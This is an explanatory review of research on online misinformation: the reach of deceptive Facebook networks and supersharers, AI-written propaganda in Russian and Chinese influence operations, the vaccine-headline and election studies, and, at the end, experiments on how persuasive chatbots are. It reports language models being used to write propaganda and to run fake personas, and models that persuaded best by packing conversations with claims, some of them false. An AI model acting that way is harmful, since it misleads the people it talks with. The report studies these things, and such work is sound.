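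Over about eight months, the networks reached at least 37 million people on Facebook, or 15% of its active adult users in the United States, and 3 million on Instagram. Three networks accounted for nearly 80% of the people reached on Facebook, while eight reached fewer than 1,000 people each.

The largest network, with 13.4 million viewers, belonged to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA. Its fake profiles posed as citizens of many backgrounds and political views. Rally Forge's own accounts reached only 1.3 million people, while 13 million saw its posts because users, Pages or Groups outside the network reshared them. Some people saw them both ways. Across all 49 networks, fewer than 6% of the people who saw the content on Facebook, or about 2 million, passed it on, probably without knowing that they were helping the networks. Paid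 advertisements added only about 545,000 Facebook users whom the networks had not reached in other ways.

Viewers tended to be older and more conservative than other Facebook users. They also spent more time on the site and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. This was true whether they saw the posts directly from the networks or through somebody else. Many of them may therefore already have agreed with what they saw.

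The posts were also a small part of what these people saw. Among participants in a linked study who had seen at least one such post, the posts made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they saw on Facebook in the 41 days before the election. Even at the 99th percentile, the figure was 3%. Facebook counts a view when a post has been on the screen for more than a quarter of a second, so some of the 37 million people probably took in nothing.

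Appel and colleagues also found that people who had seen posts from two of the money-making networks were worse at telling true claims from false ones, but the difference largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier characteristics and habits. They warn against concluding either that the networks had an effect or that they had none.

The estimate of 37 million is probably too low. Meta may have missed some networks, it had not kept all the data on others, and the figures exclude comments, which Rally Forge used heavily.

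### Few sharers, and sometimes few viewers

Almost every study finds that a small group of people shares most of the false content. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered American voters on the platform from August to November 2020. They found that 2,107 of these voters, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the group's links to fake news. The study defined fake news as political content from websites that look like news outlets but lack the editorial processes that make news accurate. This definition would include true stories on those sites and miss false stories in reputable newspapers.

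These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, 59% were women, and 64% were registered Republicans. At most about 7% of the accounts appeared to be automated. Three quarters of their posts were retweets, so the researchers think most supersharers repeatedly retweeted by hand.

*Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of AI-generated political images on X (formerly Twitter), cites earlier research which found that 0.1% of users shared nearly 80% of the fake news on Twitter during the 2016 election. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) also concludes that a small number of content creators are responsible for a disproportionate share of false information.

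A few people can post almost all false content and still reach a large audience. In the Twitter study, 5.2% of the voters followed at least one supersharer, about 17 times the supersharers' own share of the panel. Supersharers supplied only about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. If Twitter had banned all of them, most of their followers would still have had access to fake news from other accounts.

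The main estimates of concentration therefore differ both in what they count and in whether they measure sharing or viewing.

| Study and platform | What counts | Activity measured | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| González-Bailón and colleagues, Facebook | Posts that fact-checkers rated false | Resharing | About 1% of users did most of it |
| Baribi-Bartov and colleagues, Twitter | Political links to fake news sites | Sharing | 0.3% of voters did 80% of it |
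| Appel and colleagues, Facebook | Anything from deceptive networks, true or false | Viewing | 1% of users had 55% of views |
| Appel and colleagues, Instagram | Anything from deceptive networks, true or false | Viewing | 1% of users had 96% of views |

Viewing was less concentrated on Facebook than on Twitter in 2016, where the figure was 80%. The comparison is rough because researchers had to use the accounts people followed to infer who had seen the links on Twitter.

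The number of people a false claim persuades can depend on how concentrated its views are. Suppose a claim gets 10 million views, either from 10 million people who each see it once or from 100,000 people who each see it 100 times. If 1 person in 100,000 believes the claim on first seeing it, and further views make no difference, the first audience yields 100 converts and the second yields one. If instead nobody believes the claim until they have seen it ten times, at which point 1 person in 1,000 does, the first audience yields no converts and the second yields 100.

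An audience can include a small group that sees content many times and a much larger group that sees it only a few times. The deceptive networks had 175 million views on Facebook from 36.8 million people, an average of 4.8 views each, but those views were unevenly spread. The most exposed 1% of Facebook users, about 2.5 million people, saw the networks' posts about 38 times each, while the other 34 million viewers saw them about 2.3 times each. If persuasion requires repetition, the first group is the main concern, but if one view can be enough, both groups are.

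### Whether cheap AI writing widens reach

The best-documented case of a propaganda outlet adopting AI is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites. They then began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles with a political slant. Researchers know this because the site accidentally published some of the instructions and the model's notes.

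Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative propaganda* that after the site adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during its busier period beforehand, and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment with 880 Americans, its AI-written articles on the war in Ukraine were about as persuasive as the ones it had copied, and people found the site equally credible.

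Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read the site. If its total audience had stayed the same, each article would have had 58% fewer readers on average. More articles widen reach only if they attract people who would not have come otherwise, for example through a search on a new topic. The AI articles may instead have been meant to make the site look like a real news outlet. Alongside them, the operation published more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, and so did members of the US Congress. AI may therefore have helped a few stories spread by making their source look genuine, even if hardly anyone read the other articles.

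Researchers who track influence operations mostly find that they produce a lot of content but reach few people. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the research company Graphika, reviewed operations that used AI, most of them linked to Russia or China. It concludes that AI made the operations faster and larger, but that the content was often crude and, judging by engagement figures, had limited reach among real users. One Russian operation, CopyCop, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but its posts received minimal engagement.

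Engagement is an imperfect guide to reach, though, because most people look at posts without liking, sharing or commenting on them. One of Graphika's own examples is a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels that used AI voices and images. The network had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some of its videos had no comments. Either many of the views were fake or many people watched without commenting. The French agency that monitors foreign interference also reported that CopyCop had very high visibility, despite its low engagement.

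The content may also be getting better. Two Six Technologies, which sells research on influence operations, uses data from 2024 to 2026 to argue that Russian and Chinese accounts on X are moving away from crude AI content towards more convincing posts.

A case in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one of OpenAI's reports on operations it has shut down, suggests that a post's reach depends partly on how many followers the account has. A user connected with a Russian network generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold difference in views.

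Several other operations in the same report had tiny audiences on social media. One that targeted Argentina ran Facebook Pages with a few hundred followers, and its typical posts got fewer than ten reactions, comments or shares. It had more success with regional news outlets, which published its articles. OpenAI rated the operation a low 4 on the Breakout Scale because of those articles. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far content spreads between communities and platforms and into mainstream media. It doesn't count how many people see the content, so an article that very few people read can raise an operation's rating.

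More automation has not guaranteed a larger audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logging in and posting on several platforms. OpenAI gave the lowest rating on the scale to one of the operations it exposed that month, because it found no sign that the content had spread beyond X and most of the posts it identified got little or no engagement.

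The operation that spread furthest by this measure relied heavily on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, although the group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for its superiors. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that local employees who apparently did not know about the Russian connection produced much of the centre's material themselves.

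OpenAI has an interest in showing that people who misuse its products achieve little, and it cannot see what operators do with other companies' models. But its findings are consistent with Graphika's and with the evidence from 2020 that a network's reach depends on who shares its posts.

Music offers an analogy. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks draw only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, meaning they did not come from genuine listeners. If that proportion still held, real people listening to AI music would account for less than half a percent of all streams.

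Deezer's figures show that supply can grow enormously without a matching audience, but they exaggerate the gap. The upload figures count only new songs, while the streaming figures include decades of older music, and most new songs by humans presumably get few listeners too. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. AI posts might reach a much larger audience on a social media platform that recommended them as freely as any others.

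Chatbots draw on websites to answer questions, so propaganda on a site with almost no human visitors could still reach readers through them. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of sites 33% of the time. FDD (2026), an American think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts and reported that 57% of the answers cited "state-aligned propaganda". It defined the term broadly, including Al Jazeera and Turkey's main news agency, and it had told the chatbots to cite their sources. Both tests measure how chatbots answer selected questions. To estimate reach, researchers would also need to know how many people ask such questions in ordinary use.

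### Imitating a crowd

The cases so far mostly involve AI that writes content for accounts with small audiences. Some researchers worry more about large numbers of AI accounts that act together while appearing to be independent people. Users often judge a post partly by how others react to it, and platforms tend to promote posts that attract reactions. A convincing group of fake accounts could therefore get attention from real people that no single account could get alone.

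Fake crowds used to require either many workers or a lot of copying, and identical messages are easy to spot. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines how AI could remove the need for identical messages by rewording one message for many accounts. This could affect belief as well as attention, because people tend to find a claim more credible when they have heard it before. AI accounts could also reply to people. In an interview for Georgetown's McCourt School, researchers who study state propaganda said AI may make fake personas more responsive and trolling more adaptive.

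There is good evidence that fake engagement is easy to buy. Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought over 100,000 reactions on seven platforms, delivered by more than 30,000 fake accounts. Some of these reactions went to AI-generated posts. Prices were still low, although several platforms had become better at removing fake accounts. This shows that a sender can pay to make a post look popular, but not that real people then engage with it.

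*Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of election rumours on Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's media company, found that the more often users had seen a rumour, the more likely they were to have shared it. The study concludes that each extra exposure substantially raised the chance of sharing, but this is uncertain for two reasons. Its figure for ten exposures includes people who had already shared the rumour after the first, so the figure would tend to rise with the number of exposures even if later ones were no more effective than earlier ones. People who see a rumour many times also tend to follow others who believe it, which makes them more likely to share it however often they see it.

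Rally Forge is probably the best real example of a fake crowd that found a large audience. In 2020, before generative AI was widely available, enough real users reshared posts from its fake citizens to increase the audience tenfold. A similar operation would need far fewer staff today. But the second-largest network in the same study, run from Kosovo, reached 10.5 million people with six fake user accounts and a comedy Page it had hijacked, so an existing audience evidently worked about as well as a fake crowd.

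The networks of fake accounts using AI that researchers have found so far have performed poorly. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe accounts linked to an operation called Sneer Review, which used AI to write both posts and the comments beneath them but got little engagement from anyone else. Graphika's *The "OrdinAIry People" Who Couldn't Steal Christmas* (2025) calls another group of invented AI personas "mundane, and even a little bizarre." Leaked documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, wants to run sophisticated campaigns that tailor messages to individual users, but as of November 2025 Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign in practice.

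Researchers are most likely to catch the clumsiest operations, so these failures are weak evidence of how well a good imitation would work. A successful crowd of fake accounts would also leave few of the usual signs, because most of its reach would come from real people. If it persuaded one Page with a million followers to reshare a post, the fake accounts might contribute almost none of the views.

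## What online misinformation does to beliefs, votes and health

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined the reach and persuasiveness of vaccine stories on Facebook in early 2021 to estimate how much they reduced Americans' willingness to get vaccinated against Covid-19. They concluded that the stories fact-checkers had flagged did little harm in total, while unflagged stories, many from respected newspapers, did a great deal.

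### Measuring 13,206 links

The researchers began with two survey experiments, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items about vaccines that fact-checkers had debunked. They said before and afterwards how willing they were to take a Covid vaccine. Seeing one debunked item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly by party, age, gender or initial intentions, but some items had much larger effects than others.

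The other experiment had 10,122 participants and used 90 vaccine stories widely shared on Facebook. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which party it favoured, and whether it suggested the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect on vaccination intentions. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for how harmful each headline made the vaccine look. Whether a story came from a mainstream or a low-quality outlet also made no significant difference.

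At most about 110 people saw each of the 90 headlines, too few to measure the effect of any single headline well. The researchers instead used the pattern across headlines to make predictions. Allen (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, describes the method as a combination of lab experiments, crowdsourcing and machine learning. The researchers took 13,206 links about the vaccine from the first three months of 2021, each shared publicly more than 100 times, and predicted how each would affect intentions. They then weighted each prediction by the number of people who had seen the link and averaged the result over Facebook's 233 million American users.

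The links had 2.7 billion views in total. The table gives estimates for the two kinds of harmful story, as cited in *Study*, a news report from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP. A convert here is someone who would have intended to get vaccinated without seeing the stories.

| | Flagged by fact-checkers | Unflagged but vaccine-skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
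| Fall in vaccination intentions, averaged over all US users | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |
| Converts implied by that fall | About 117,000 | About 5.3 million |

### Why the weaker stories did more harm

Dividing converts by views shows how persuasive each kind of story was. Flagged stories made about 117,000 converts from 8.7 million views, or 1.3 per 100 views. If the unflagged skeptical stories had 500 million views (an invented figure that fits the range in the table), their 5.3 million converts would come to about 1.1 per 100 views. A flagged story would be about a quarter more persuasive per view, but the unflagged stories would have 57 times as many views. Multiplying 57 by the ratio of the two rates, about 0.8, gives the 46-fold difference in impact that the researchers report.

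Flagged stories had few viewers partly because Facebook pushed them down people's feeds. Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, adds that fringe outlets have small audiences and that platforms often remove their content quickly. The flagged stories would have needed roughly 400 million views to do as much harm as the unflagged ones. Without moderation, the 46-fold difference might have been much smaller, so it doesn't show that moderation was a waste of effort.

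The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined, and reached over a fifth of Facebook's American users. At 1.1 converts per 100 views, it would have made about 600,000. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), but more than 90% of people browsing social media read only the headline. Because the headline was true, fact-checkers had no false statement to flag.

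How much harm misinformation did depends on what counts as misinformation. The researchers argue in Scientific American that "fake news" in the narrow sense causes only a very small part of what people get wrong. Someone who counts only false claims could cite their study as evidence that misinformation on Facebook barely affected vaccination, while someone who also counts misleading headlines could cite it as evidence of enormous harm.

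### How far to trust the estimate

The researchers also estimated that about three million more Americans would have got vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the skeptical stories. The figure comes from what MIT Sloan calls an "exploratory analysis". It assumes that a little over half of the 5.4 million people whose intentions the flagged and unflagged stories changed would otherwise have got vaccinated.

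The survey experiments required participants to view headlines, whereas people on Facebook can scroll past a headline without taking it in. If only a third of the people Facebook counted as viewers had noticed the headlines, the estimate would fall from three million to one million. The 46-fold ratio would stay the same if people were equally likely to notice flagged and unflagged stories. Lurid false headlines may attract more attention, but not close to 46 times as much.

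Stated intentions are also a weak measure of actual vaccination. Participants answered soon after seeing a headline, and the effects of persuasion often fade within weeks. Many American adults were not yet eligible for a vaccine in early 2021, so a change of mind had to last until they were eligible before it could affect whether they got vaccinated. Some people put off by a story in February may have got vaccinated that summer, and the harm to them would have been a few months without protection.

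The method also adds up the effects of different headlines, so two headlines that each lower intentions by one point together lower them by two. This matters a lot because the average user saw almost 12 vaccine links in the three months. If 100 million users each saw five skeptical stories and only the first had any effect, intentions would fall by about 0.5 points instead of 2.3. But a second story about a death might make the first more believable, and adding the effects would then underestimate the total.

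The estimate also assumes that nothing would have replaced the skeptical stories. Many people who missed the *Tribune* story on Facebook could have heard about the doctor elsewhere. Some of the other links probably encouraged people to get vaccinated, so the estimate does not measure Facebook's net effect on vaccination.

VaccineNation calls the finding a "lower bound" because the data cover links but not photographs, videos or text posts. But forced exposure, fading effects and replacement stories all suggest that the estimate for links is too high, so the true total could be above or below three million. The conclusion that unflagged stories did far more harm than flagged ones is much more secure, since most of these problems affect both kinds of story.

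### Russian accounts on Twitter

Evidence on votes comes from people's real feeds instead of survey experiments. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 presidential campaign and recorded which posts from Russian accounts appeared in each person's feed. They also asked the users about the candidates and eight policy issues in April and again just before the election, and the polling company YouGov asked afterwards how they had voted.

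The campaign reached many people, but its posts were a small part of most feeds. About 63% of the sample had at least one Russian post in their feed, which suggests that 32 million Americans could have seen one. Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts. In the last month of the campaign, feeds contained an average of about four Russian posts a day (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and most of them presumably preferred Donald Trump already.

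Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between these posts and changes in people's opinions or votes. A null result could mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to find one, so they also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out effects above a chosen size. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. This limit is generous, since a shift of that size could turn an evenly divided public into one that splits about 58 to 42.

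Eady and colleagues estimated that Trump lost 0.18 switchers per 100 people because of Russian posts, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. They compare the top of this range with Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 percentage points, but the comparison needs two corrections. Each person who switches candidates moves the margin by two votes, which doubles the possible effect. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, which reduces it to about a fifth. With both corrections, the top of the range would change the margin by about a third of a point, well short of what Clinton needed in Wisconsin.

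The study is observational, and Eady and colleagues stress that they can't be confident about cause and effect. Because the posts mostly reached committed Republicans, the study also provides little evidence about how the posts would have affected undecided voters. It also doesn't cover Facebook or the hacking of Democrats' e-mails. A foreign campaign can also do damage if publicity about it makes people doubt that an election was fair.

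### Leaving Facebook before an election

Two large experiments in 2020 provide better evidence about cause and effect, but neither isolates misinformation. In one, Meta removed political advertisements, whether true or false, from people's feeds. In the other, described in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave the platforms. Someone who leaves Facebook stops seeing reputable news and their friends' opinions as well as false rumours.

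The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of these users $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 to stay away for just the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of five weeks' absence. Staying away had almost no effect on polarisation, turnout or the perceived legitimacy of the election. But it reduced political participation, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online.

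The result for votes is less clear. Allcott and colleagues counted a vote for Trump as +1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered Trump's net votes by 2.6 per 100 people (95% range 0.5 to 4.6), the same change as if 1.3 people in every 100 had switched from Trump to Biden. The result passed the usual test of statistical significance but narrowly failed the stricter one the researchers had chosen in advance because they were testing several outcomes.

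The true effect is probably smaller. Leaving Facebook barely changed what people thought of Trump, and given the usual link between liking him and voting for him, that change would predict a fall of only about 0.8 net votes. Advertisements are also unlikely to explain the effect. In the advertising experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that about two thirds of the partisan presidential advertisements in the control group's feeds were pro-Democratic, so avoiding them should, if anything, have hurt Biden.

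A study has about a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the true effect is 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate, so that is roughly the smallest effect it could reliably have detected. The table gives this figure for all three studies, counting each person who switches candidates as two net votes.

| What differed between people | Sample | Estimated effect, net votes per 100 people | Smallest effect reliably detectable |
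|---|---|---|---|
| Russian posts in their Twitter feed, 2016 | 1,496 | 0.4 fewer for Trump | 3.3 |
| Five weeks without Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 2.6 fewer for Trump | 2.9 |
| Six weeks of political advertisements on Facebook, 2020 | 36,906 | 2.0 more for the party whose advertisements they mainly saw | 3.1 |

Each study would probably have missed an effect of two net votes per 100 people, more than twice Trump's margin in Wisconsin. "No detectable effect" on votes is therefore compatible with an effect large enough to decide a close election, although that doesn't make such an effect likely. The advertisements also worked in opposite directions for the two parties' supporters, so any effects on the two groups would have mostly cancelled out.

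Small effects can also be good value for a campaign. The estimate for Facebook advertising is about 14 net votes per $1,000, with a 95% range from about −1 to 30. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of six votes per $1,000 for television. Facebook advertising could therefore be more than twice as cost-effective as television, or worthless, and a randomised experiment with tens of thousands of people was not precise enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

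The limits on turnout effects are tighter, but the experiments could still have missed important ones. The deactivation experiment ruled out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points, and the advertising experiment apparently ruled out effects larger than 0.69 points. (The paper on the advertising experiment gives the figure as 0.0069 percentage points, which appears to be an error in the units.) Facebook's election-day message in 2010 raised turnout by an estimated 0.39 points. Neither experiment could have ruled out an effect of that size, which would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of votes.

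### Whether people believe more false claims

False posts might change what people believe without changing how they vote. In the deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook became slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, by 0.042 standard deviations. For example, they were less likely to believe that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots. The improvement was about 7% of the gap between graduates and non-graduates on the same measure, which was 0.57 standard deviations. The result failed the researchers' stricter test, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 standard deviations or more.

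Leaving Facebook also made people worse at recognising real news events, by 0.098 standard deviations. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, found that people who deactivated their accounts lost a similar amount of news knowledge. Facebook seems to inform people about current events and may also make them slightly more likely to believe rumours. A study that measured only the average of these two effects could easily find no effect.

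Changing the mix of posts users saw had even less effect than leaving the platform. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a 2020 experiment on 23,377 users that cut the content they saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims.

The newest evidence is from Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*. They analysed two panels of Americans who let YouGov track their devices, one of 624 people around the 2020 election and one of 1,010 during the pandemic. Every two weeks or every month, the researchers picked widely shared news stories and asked participants whether the central claims were true. They scored participants from 0 to 1 on their ability to tell true claims from false ones. The average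 score was about 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5.

In the tracking data, time spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not significantly related to this score. People who reported using YouTube more scored slightly better, as did people in the pandemic panel who reported using Twitter more, but Li and colleagues suspect that errors in the self-reports explain this. The standard errors for the self-reports were about 0.003, so the researchers would probably have detected a change of just under 0.01 in the score for each one-unit increase in use.

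The pandemic panel's finding doesn't conflict with the vaccine study's, although the panel ran from December 2020 to June 2021, which includes the three months that the vaccine study covers. Someone who believed the *Tribune* headline would have answered correctly on a test of true and false claims, because a doctor really had died two weeks after his vaccination. A test like this can't detect people who draw the wrong conclusion from a true story, and the vaccine study suggests that such conclusions caused most of the harm. Li and colleagues also measured time on each platform, not exposure to false posts, and they say that social media could still mislead particular groups.

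### Attacks on refugees

Violence is hard to study with randomised experiments, so the best evidence comes from natural experiments. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) examined 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks from January 2015. Two thirds were attacks on property, such as graffiti on refugee homes, and 534 were assaults. They measured online hostility by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party.

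In weeks when the AfD's Facebook page had many posts about refugees, attacks on refugees rose more in places where many people used the page. This could simply mean that hostile places have both more AfD supporters and more attacks when refugees are in the news. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at major Facebook outages and local internet outages. During both, the link between hostile posts and attacks disappeared.

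The pattern also appeared when Müller and Schwarz measured Facebook use by the number of local users of Nutella's page, which is not obviously political. Posts on the AfD's page about other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks on refugees. The link was also weaker in weeks when football or Brexit dominated the news. The published version, *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), also reports that right-wing posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports.

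The internet outages provide less evidence than the size of the dataset suggests. The study covers almost 496,000 municipality-weeks (one municipality in one week), but the summary statistics imply that only about 310 of them had an outage. At the average rate, we would expect about two attacks in those 310. If outages prevented every attack, the count would be zero, but it would also be zero about 12% of the time if outages had no effect.

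The Facebook outages are more informative because they affected the whole country in about nine of the 111 weeks. At the average rate, those weeks would have had about 270 incidents. If incidents were independent, the study could reliably have detected a national fall of about a sixth. But incidents came in waves, and comparing towns with many and few Facebook users is harder than comparing national totals, so the smallest fall it could reliably detect was larger. Some attackers may also have waited until Facebook was working again, in which case the outages would have delayed attacks without preventing them.

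Despite these weaknesses, the study is some of the best evidence that online content can lead to violence, because other explanations would have to account for why the link vanished when Facebook went down. Müller and Schwarz argue that social media spreads existing hostility and pushes some potential attackers into acting, not that it creates hatred "out of thin air". The evidence is not specific to false content, since a true story about a crime by a refugee could have the same effect as an invented one.

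### Measles in Samoa

The evidence on health is weaker outside surveys. *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* presents the measles outbreak in Samoa as an example of uncontrolled misinformation. In July 2018, two Samoan children died after nurses mistakenly mixed the measles vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. Opponents of vaccination became more active on Facebook, and measles vaccination coverage fell to 31%. The outbreak, the next year, caused more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in a country of about 200,000 people.

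If Facebook posts caused even a tenth of those deaths, a campaign with a small audience by global standards did terrible harm. But parents had a strong reason to fear vaccination regardless of the posts, since two children had just died after the nurses' mistake. The government also suspended measles vaccination for months after those two deaths. Nobody can tell from this one case how far coverage would have fallen without the posts.

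During the outbreak, a vaccination campaign reached 95% of eligible people. Most parents of unvaccinated children were evidently willing to vaccinate them in some circumstances, although many may have changed their minds because other people's children were dying. A message that permanently convinces hardly anyone can therefore still do serious harm if it delays vaccination until after an outbreak has begun.

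### What a null result can hide

An experiment can find almost no effect on the average user and still miss serious harm to a few. Suppose, for illustration, that Facebook pushes one user in 10,000 into violence. About 5,400 people in the deactivation experiment received the offer to stay away for six weeks, so the experiment would have prevented about 0.5 cases of violence on average, too few for any survey to detect. At the same rate, Facebook would push about 23,000 of its 233 million American users into violence.

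Less extreme harms can also be limited to certain users. The deactivation experiment found no average effect on how legitimate people thought the election was, and ruled out average changes of more than 0.04 standard deviations. But Allcott and colleagues found that access to Facebook lowered perceived legitimacy among the half of participants who had used it most. They tested many subgroups, so this could be a fluke, but it is what we would expect if only heavy use does harm.

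Persuasion is harder to detect when exposure is concentrated in a few people. In the study of Russian accounts, 1% of respondents, or about 15 people, had 70% of the exposures. If the posts had persuaded five of them to switch to Trump, his support in the whole sample would have risen by only a third of a percentage point. The smallest change the study could reliably have detected was about 1.6 points.

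An effect can also be too small to detect but large in total. Suppose a researcher had hidden vaccine stories from randomly chosen Facebook users in early 2021, when about half of users intended to get vaccinated. The table shows how many people the experiment would have needed in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the effects that Allen, Watts and Rand estimated in the vaccine study.

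| Stories hidden | Outcome | Estimated effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Intention to get vaccinated | 0.05 points | About 16 million |
| Unflagged but skeptical | Intention to get vaccinated | 2.28 points | About 7,500 |
| Flagged and unflagged skeptical | Vaccination | 1.3 points | About 24,000 |

No ordinary experiment could have detected the roughly 117,000 people whom flagged stories supposedly converted. But an experiment about the size of the deactivation study, run at the right time, would probably have found an effect on intentions if the larger estimate of 2.28 points was correct. A null result would have been strong evidence against that estimate.

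An effect that seems negligible in one unit can look larger in another. In the deactivation experiment, five weeks away from Facebook reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, though this was not significant under the researchers' stricter test. But that hostility has grown by an average of only 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the estimate were right, leaving Facebook for five weeks would have undone about a year and a half of that growth.

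Even a huge experiment on individuals would miss some effects on society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), a review of the conflicting evidence on social media, argues that researchers can't readily infer long-term or society-wide outcomes from effects on individuals. Someone who leaves Facebook still talks to friends who use it and reads newspapers that compete for clicks on it. If Facebook makes those friends and newspapers more hostile, that affects people who quit as well as people who stay, and comparing the two groups won't reveal the effect. In the 2010 voting experiment, the estimated effect through close friends was more than four times the direct effect.

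The total effect can also be smaller than an experiment on individuals suggests, because people influence one another. A false story that spreads widely is more likely to attract a rebuttal than one that only a few thousand participants see. If Facebook had hidden the *Tribune* story from everyone, many of the same people might have seen it on television.

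## How persuasive AI chatbots are in experiments and in ordinary use

Persuaders have usually had to choose between reaching many people, as a newspaper does, and answering each person's objections, as a canvasser does. A chatbot could do both. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Most experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a conversation has begun, not how often such conversations happen.

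### What a conversation adds

The largest set of experiments comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Most of the models had instructions to argue for a particular side. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, their ratings moved by 9.4 points in the average condition.

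Part of a chatbot's persuasive effect comes from the conversation itself. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, shifted people's views by 6.9 points, while talking to the same model shifted them by about 10.5. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in their views remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points to a chatbot's persuasive effect. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Later adjustments to a model's behaviour, known as post-training, could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

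Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as GPT-4o was in August 2024. People who can't afford to build a leading model can therefore still achieve a high conversion rate.

### More claims, and more false ones

The models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Hackenburg's team randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models that concentrated on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that appealed to the participant's moral values did worse than those given only that basic instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

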